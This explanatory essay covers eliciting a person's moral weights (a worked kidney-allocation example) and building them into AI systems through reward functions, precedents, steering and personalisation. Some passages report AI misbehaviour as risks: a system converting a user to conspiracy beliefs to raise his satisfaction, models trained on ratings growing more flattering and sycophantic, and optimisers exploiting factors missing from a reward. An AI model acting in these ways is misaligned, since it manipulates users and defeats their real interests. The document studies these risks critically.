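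One reply is that people build their preferences from reasons and values, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think. In their account, a person evaluates the options under separate concepts such as need or fairness, trades these off where possible, and then decides. The concepts could be stable even if the trade-off changes with the question. Ruth may always care about orphaned children and about medical benefit without having a fixed rate for trading one against the other.

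Constructing a preference can also be a legitimate way to make up one's mind, and Keswani and colleagues suggest that this may be why some participants came to rely on fewer factors. The elicitor still has some influence, because a different list of factors might have led Ruth to a different view. Asking in two formats and reporting both figures is therefore sensible. A rate of "four to eight years" is less precise than "eight years", but her answer to someone else is more likely to fall within it.

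### Factors that change direction

Some philosophers also doubt fixed weights because they think a factor's moral force depends on the rest of the case. This view, *particularism*, is most closely associated with Jonathan Dancy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, a feature that makes one action better can make another worse and make no difference to a third. For example, the fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it as a protest against an unjust law.

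Ruth's weights are numerical versions of what philosophers call *contributory* principles, which hold that a feature always counts for or against an option, though other features may outweigh it. If a patient beats the three children who live with him, Ruth may think that his children are no reason to save him, or even a reason against it. At 0.80 per child, the formula would still add 2.40 to his score, as much as 24 years of life would add.

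Defenders of general principles, or *generalists*, can reply by adding a condition to the principle, as in "children count if the patient treats them well", just as analysts add one to a fitted model. Particularists answer that there is no obvious end to the exceptions. They also distinguish such conditions from reasons. That a patient doesn't beat his children isn't itself a reason to give him a kidney, though it allows his being a parent to be one. This distinction makes little difference to an elicitor, who can put the condition in the formula either way. But the number of exceptions matters, because a few hundred answers can test only a few of them.

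Generalists can also look for a constant reason that explains the changing one. A person's children may count only because losing a parent usually harms them, and preventing harm may always count. The violent father then fits the principle, since his children might be better off without him. Particularists doubt that even such basic reasons are constant. They say that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this is no reason to do it.

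W. D. Ross takes a position in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes him as a generalist about which considerations count and a particularist about what a person should do overall. If Ruth agrees with Ross, each weight should keep the same sign from case to case, but its size may change.

The plain weighted sum predicted about 90% of choices in the kidney studies, but this supports fixed weights only for cases like the ones tested. Those cases contained only a few facts in a fixed table, with none of the unusual circumstances that would turn a reason for a choice into a reason against it, so the result doesn't refute particularism. An elicitor should therefore ask Ruth when a child would *not* count in a patient's favour, and record her answer next to the weight.

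### Which policy to learn

If Ruth's operative, stated and endorsed policies differ, someone has to decide which one an AI system should learn.

The best argument for her operative policy is that her choices respond to considerations her rule left out. They also reflect trade-offs she can't put into numbers. Particularists would add that her judgment of a whole case may be better than the rule it breaks. The danger is that the system will copy her biases, including any bias against offenders, along with her values.

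Her stated policy has the advantage that she can explain it and others can check whether the system follows it. If she sits on a hospital committee, she is accountable for the rule she announced. A system that used her inferred weights instead would replace what she said with a statistician's conclusion about her. But she may have stated the rule without foreseeing how it would affect some patients.

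Her endorsed policy is the best target for a system that acts in her name, because it is the only one she has accepted after reviewing both her rule and her choices. That review gives her a chance to reject a bias. But this assumes that reflection improves her views, and the policy she endorses may depend on the order of the cases or on the interviewer.

### Earlier and later selves

Even an endorsed policy can change, and Keswani and colleagues want an AI system to follow only the legitimate changes. They also discuss people who use many factors in every session. If these people have not formed a view yet, the elicitor should show them more cases. If they prefer to deliberate from scratch each time, the system could follow their current view and point out their inconsistencies.

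The problem is harder when the system can change the person. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight answers to the question of whose values should count. The table lists six of them.

| Whose values count | Argument for | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The initial self | The system seems to gain nothing by changing the person's mind | Early mistakes become permanent |
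| The final self | People often judge better in retrospect | The system can succeed by making the person easier to please |
| The self at each moment | Each self lives through its own moment | The system may sacrifice the present self to create a more satisfied one |
| The self the person would have become without the system | People can still change naturally | The system can't help them improve on that |
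| One privileged self, such as a well-informed one | It can exclude known biases | Someone has to decide which self that is |
| Every possible self, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | No self loses | The system may have to do nothing |

The other two answers also use the self at each moment, but one forbids any influence on the person's values and the other makes the system ignore the future.

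One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He loses 100 points from the first exposure, but it turns him into a believer who gains 100 points from each later one. Over three rounds, a system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment gets the highest total by converting him. Serving only his initial self would prevent this, but the same rule fails for Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. The system would push him into becoming a poet anyway.

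Carroll and colleagues conclude that every answer either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious, and that there may be no definitive solution. They are still fairly optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a definitive solution. For Ruth, these problems matter most with an assistant she talks to for years, because it has far more chances to change her mind than a program that only applies her finished profile.

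### The case against learning preferences at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target, whichever self they belong to. A preference ranks options but doesn't include the reasons for the ranking, so a system can't tell how the person would want it extended to new situations. Preferences can be incomplete, differ between settings, and change without becoming better informed. They can also be unacceptable, and a theory of how to satisfy preferences doesn't explain which ones deserve to be satisfied.

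They would still allow a system to learn a single set of weights for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one consideration against another. For broader systems, they propose norms that suit the system's role and that the people affected have agreed on. A general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, which would admit uncertainty about what its user values, leave hard choices to the user, let the user's values develop without manipulation, and refuse to harm others.

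Under this proposal, someone still has to find out which norms people accept, and people's judgments about norms could be biased too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the content of the norms to society. Part of their criticism applies less to Ruth's answers than to ordinary preferences, because the elicitor asked her who *should* get the kidney, which is a question about a norm, and her endorsed policy comes with reasons.

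They accept that an assistant must still learn what each user prefers. Ruth's weights would therefore still be useful, within the limits of the agreed norms. If a hospital's rules forbade considering criminal records, the system would ignore her weight of −0.60 on them, whether it reflected a value or a bias.

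## Putting the result into an AI system

By now Ruth's elicitor has her weights with their intervals, a principle in her own words, a list of factors she wants ignored, and her verdicts on about 60 cases. An AI system can use this material in four main ways.

| Form | What the system does with it | How it tends to fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward function | Adds up the weighted factors and picks the option with the highest score | Anything without a weight counts for nothing |
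| Written principles | Reads them before it answers | Vague words get the model's usual meaning, not Ruth's |
| Library of precedents | Finds similar cases that Ruth has judged and follows those verdicts | The cases it finds are similar in ways that don't matter |
| Direct steering | Shifts the model's internal activity towards answers like Ruth's | The effect is weak and hard to inspect |

### Weights as a reward function

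The kidney study by Freedman and colleagues used survey answers in a working algorithm for kidney exchanges, which serve patients who have a willing but medically incompatible donor. Two patients can swap donors if each is compatible with the other's donor. Exchanges use an algorithm to find the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

Once 289 online participants had judged every pair of the eight possible patients, a choice model gave each kind of patient a score. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness scored 1.00. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003. According to these scores, participants would pick the first patient over the second with a probability of 1.00 ÷ (1.00 + 0.24), or about 81%. The algorithm uses the scores only to break ties:

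1. It finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the scores.
2. Among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

The team compared this algorithm with an ordinary one in 20 simulated runs of five years each. Both matched about 62% of patients with a donor. The ordinary algorithm treated all eight kinds of patient alike, while the new one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest. Almost all the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

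When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed. With only eight kinds of patient, the results depended mostly on the ranking. A system ranking thousands of patients still needs Ruth's exchange rates, because they determine the ranking. The researchers called their work a proof of concept and advised against using these scores in a real kidney exchange, partly because their participants were neither medical experts nor people with a stake in it.

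Some systems have to choose a whole sequence of actions, such as a route. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues developed their method for such tasks, and it learns what each value means separately from the weight a person gives it. Suppose a city route takes 1.8 units of time and 2.0 of fuel, and a motorway route takes 2.1 and 1.2. For a driver who gives time twice the weight of fuel, the weighted total is 5.6 in the city and 5.4 on the motorway, so this driver takes the motorway even though it is slower and time matters more to them.

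To learn what each value means, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons in which an expert states how much better one route serves a value, not just which route is better. Without this information, the program could rank the routes correctly on each value and still combine the values wrongly. To learn a person's weights, the program starts with a trial set, computes how someone with those weights would behave, and adjusts the weights until this behaviour matches the person's.

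The method assumes that everyone means the same thing by each value, that people choose rationally, and that their weights simply add up. The team has tested it only on simulated drivers and firefighters. Ruth may mean something other than years of life by "medical benefit", which would violate the first assumption.

### Principles and precedents

A developer can instead give a language model Ruth's principle as an instruction. The work on extracting principles has shown that combining several of them is difficult, and the model may also understand a principle differently from Ruth. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes an extreme test in which researchers gave a model a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity. The model behaved quite well and recognised harmful answers better than one trained on human ratings. But nobody had defined "good for humanity",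 so the model relied on whatever meaning it had picked up from its training data. The researchers found that more specific principles gave better control.

Past verdicts can make a principle more specific. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, borrowed a procedure from the courts:

1. A program retrieves past cases whose text resembles that of the new case.
2. A person or a language model marks each one as a precedent or as too different to apply.
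3. The verdicts on the chosen precedents decide the new case.

A test with 156 online participants compared precedents with written guidelines on two tasks: judging who was at fault in personal conflicts described on Reddit, and deciding whether a Reddit comment broke its community's norms. People who used precedents matched the community's verdict more often than people who used guidelines, by 9.6 percentage points on the first task and 10.9 on the second. For the language model GPT-3.5, the gains were 25 and 23 points.

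Participants given precedents also agreed with one another more than those given guidelines. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, those with precedents scored 0.13 and 0.33, while those with guidelines scored below 0. Scores of 0.13 and 0.33 are still low, so precedents reduced disagreement but left most of it in place.

Someone has to supply the cases to be judged, and *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes starting with a few real questions. In its legal example, one question came from the owner of a mobile game company. Twenty legal experts discussed which facts would change the right kind of answer, such as whether children play the game. A language model then wrote variations that differed in one such fact. The paper proposes that members of the public judge how an AI should respond to each variation. An elicitor could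 create new cases for Ruth in the same way, by varying the ones she found hardest.

Caputo, who has since begun working with this group, points out that any two cases are alike in countless ways, so a precedent is useful only if the decision-maker knows which similarities matter. Lawyers know this problem well. In case repositories, the experts decide which similarities matter, and they may overlook what other people care about.

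Suppose Ruth's system has to choose between a childless patient who would gain 18 years and a parent of one who would gain 12, and both have waited three years. The best precedent is case 3, where she chose a parent over a childless patient who would gain four more years. A program that compares only the wording might pick case 2 because both patients there had also waited equally long, although neither had children. Ruth's weights can prevent this mistake if the program uses them to measure how far apart two cases are, so that a difference of one child counts as much as a difference of eight years. The precedents preserve details the weights leave out.

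Precedent also works differently for one person than for a court. Judges must follow earlier decisions that they may disagree with, which makes the law predictable. Ruth has no duty to stand by her earlier verdicts. If she withdraws her verdict in case 1, the system should stop using it and recheck any advice that relied on it.

### Steering a model directly

*Steering* changes a language model's internal activity as it runs, without retraining the model or adding to its prompt. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) steers a model using a person's survey answers. A small network, the value model, summarises the answers as 32 numbers. A second network turns these into a longer list of numbers, which is added to the activity in one layer of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. During training, the language model stays unchanged, or *frozen*, while the second network learns which additions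 make it choose the answers that people gave.

The researchers used World Values Survey answers from the United States and Britain on subjects such as religion, politics and immigration. They used about 130 answers from each of 848 people left out of training to predict that person's other answers.

| What makes the prediction | Whose answers it uses | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value model alone | The person's own | 78.9% |
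| Value model alone | Nobody's (an average profile) | 72.7% |
| Steered language model | The person's own | 64.9% |
| Steered language model | Nobody's (an average profile) | 63.3% |
| Steered language model | Another person's | 62.6% |
| Language model with the answers in its prompt | The person's own | 62.3% |
| Language model with the answers in its prompt | Another person's | 60.4% |

Steering beat the prompt by 2.6 points overall, but the two were practically equal on questions where people disagree most. The value model was 14 points more accurate than the language model it steered. Even with no information about the person, the value model did better than the steered model did with 130 answers. Much of the system's information about people evidently did not reach the language model. Llama-3-8B is small and old, so a current model might lose less. But for Ruth it is safer to have a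 formula compute the choice and a language model explain it.

VISTA also selects which questions to ask. On average it stopped after eight of the 131 available and kept 94% of the improvement from asking all of them, though that improvement is only a few points. In a second survey, steering raised accuracy by 11 points on questions where a person held a minority view and lowered it by 4 points where they agreed with the majority.

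The steering is equally strong for everyone, whether they have answered two questions or 130. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting its strength to how certain the profile is. They also say that nobody yet knows whether a profile built from survey answers would steer a model well on concrete dilemmas.

### How much individual data has helped

Tuning a model to one person is worthwhile only if that person prefers it to a model tuned to everyone. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which: an ordinary Llama model, one with a description of the person in its prompt, one trained on everyone's earlier ratings pooled, and one trained on the same ratings with a short learned code for each person.

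| Model | Share of first choices after one answer | Rating compared with the ordinary model (0–100 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Training on ratings clearly helped, but the personal code added only about 1.5 points to the average rating. When participants ranked the models after a full conversation, the difference between the pooled and personal versions was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Compared with the ordinary model, participants said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the personal version and 33 cents more for the pooled one. The model with a description in its prompt probably did badly mainly because its answers were shorter.

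Outdated data is unlikely to explain the small gain, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written about their preferences two years earlier still applied. Too little data per person is a more likely explanation, since Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that six conversations each were too few to measure individual differences in PRISM. The pooled model may also adapt to people indirectly, because people with different preferences tend to ask different questions.

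These results concern conversations, where most people like similar things. In the kidney studies, which had hundreds of answers per person, individual models predicted choices better than shared ones. If a developer has only a few dozen of Ruth's answers, they should check that a personal model predicts her choices better than a pooled one before relying on it.

### Missing factors and unfamiliar cases

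If Ruth's profile leaves out something she cares about, the harm depends on how many options the system can search. The omission will often make no difference when the system picks between two ordinary patients, but if it can search widely for the highest score, it may find options that score well because they sacrifice what the profile leaves out.

Suppose a hospital uses Ruth's weight of 0.10 per year of life to set the dose of a drug. Each unit adds a year of life but also causes pain, which none of her cases mentioned. If they had, her judgments would have shown that she counts pain against a dose by 0.01 times the square of the number of units.

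| Units of the drug | Score for years gained | What the pain would subtract | Ruth's full score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.50 | 2.25 | −0.75 |

A system that counts only years picks 15 units, which Ruth would consider worse than no drug. A trial with doses up to five units would not have revealed the problem, because over that range a higher dose was better for her.

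Something similar may have happened in PRISM-X. Participants rated what they liked during a conversation, not how a model might affect them over months. The models trained on these ratings wrote longer answers. On a scale of 1 to 10, they also scored about half a point higher for flattery and excessive agreement, and slightly more than half a point higher for behaving like a friend. Participants favored both traits, and this held after the researchers adjusted for length. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects, which their experiment did not measure.

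A developer can reduce the damage by limiting the search. Freedman and colleagues did this by using their scores only to break ties. The training method in PRISM-X includes a setting that controls how far the new model can move from the original. Neither approach restores a missing factor. Freedman's algorithm can't distinguish a parent of three from a childless patient of the same age, health and drinking habits, because the team dropped dependants from its list of factors.

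Weights can also fail on unfamiliar cases even when no factor is missing. The scores in Freedman's study came from choices between two individuals, so they showed how reliably people preferred one kind of patient to another, not how many other lives a patient was worth. If the exchange had simply maximised the total score, a single patient of the highest-scoring kind, at 1.00, would have outweighed one patient of each of the seven other kinds, whose scores add up to 0.48. No participant had made that judgment. The team saw this problem, so its algorithm maximises the number of transplants first.

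Ruth's system would make the same kind of mistake with a child who would gain 60 years, more than twice the highest gain she ever considered. The formula would add 6.0 to the child's score, as much as it would add for seven and a half dependants. The profile should therefore include the range of each factor she considered and the kind of choice she made, and the system should ask her about any case that is outside those ranges or involves a different kind of choice.

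### Acting when the weights are uncertain

Suppose patient A would gain five more years than patient B, and B has one more dependant. Ruth's weight for a year is 0.10. Her choices imply a weight of 0.80 for a dependant, but she hasn't finished reviewing them. The system estimates a 70% chance that she will endorse this weight and a 30% chance that she will decide dependants shouldn't count.

| | She endorses 0.80 (70%) | She decides on zero (30%) | Average |
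| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B's lead over A | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0 − 0.50 = −0.50 | 0.06 |

If the system has to act immediately, it should choose B. But B's average lead is worth only about seven months of life, and it depends on a rough guess that there is a 70% chance she endorses the weight. If that chance were 60%, A would be ahead.

If the system asks Ruth first, it can choose B when she endorses the weight and A when she doesn't. Compared with always choosing A, this gains 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21 on average, while always choosing B gains 0.06. Her answer is therefore worth 0.15, or a year and a half of life. If there is a 10% chance that her answer doesn't reflect her considered view, it is still worth about 0.11. The system should ask unless the delay or the demand on her time would outweigh that. One answer may also settle hundreds of later cases, which would make it worth far more.

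The question has to be about whether she endorses the weight. Showing her more pairs of patients wouldn't help, because her choices reflect her operative weights whether she endorses them or not. Even if the doubt were about the operative weight, showing her this pair again would be worth only 0.004. She would pick B 57% of the time if the weight were 0.80 and 38% of the time if it were zero, so one answer would be weak evidence about the weight.

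Another approach is to draw the weights at random from the range of plausible ones. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) estimated how weights varied among the 289 participants. The program in the study drew a new set of weights for each pair that joined a simulated exchange, and used it to rank the possible recipients of that pair's kidney. The patients who received kidneys had an average rank of 3.24 among the eight kinds of patient, where 1 is best. The average rank was 3.66 with one fixed set of scores and 4.06 with no scores.

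This comparison favours the new method, because the ranks come from the same randomly drawn weights that the program was meant to satisfy. Random draws still make sense for a group whose members disagree, since they give minority views some influence, but they make less sense when the uncertainty is about one person. With random draws, the system in the example above would choose B 70% of the time and gain 0.042 on average, less than the 0.06 it would gain by always choosing B.

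### Acceptance tests before deployment

The developer should test the finished system as well as the profile, and set the pass marks before seeing any results.

To test whether the system applies the profile at all, the developer can generate 300 pairs of patients and compare the system's choices with those of the formula. If they never differ, the true error rate is probably below 1%. This test is especially important for a system based on a language model, because VISTA lost a lot of accuracy between its value model and its language model. The developer should then give the system another respondent's profile. If its advice hardly changes, it is largely not using the profile.

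Changing one fact at a time shows whether the system respects Ruth's exclusions. If she has ruled out criminal records, adding a conviction to either patient's description should never change the advice. The developer should also include cases that the profile doesn't cover, such as a patient with five children or a father who beats his children. The system should ask about these cases, and the developer should count how often it fails to ask as well as how often it asks needlessly about ordinary cases.

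To look for missing factors, the developer can have the system pick the best of ten options and then the best of a thousand, and show Ruth both picks unlabelled. If she repeatedly prefers the pick from the smaller set, the system is probably sacrificing something she cares about. If the system also talks to her, the developer should measure how long and how flattering its answers are before and after adding her profile.

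Ruth herself should judge the advice on new cases, again unlabelled, alongside advice from a pooled profile and from her stated rule. A simulated Ruth is a poor substitute. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o played each participant and read the same four conversations, but picked the participant's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. Newer models may imitate people better, but the developer would have to show that they can imitate Ruth.

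The last test is a trial period in which the system only advises and Ruth makes each decision. The developer should record every case in which she rejects the advice, along with her reason. Each rejection is a new case judgment, and if several differ from the advice in the same way, the analyst should refit the weights or look for a missing factor.
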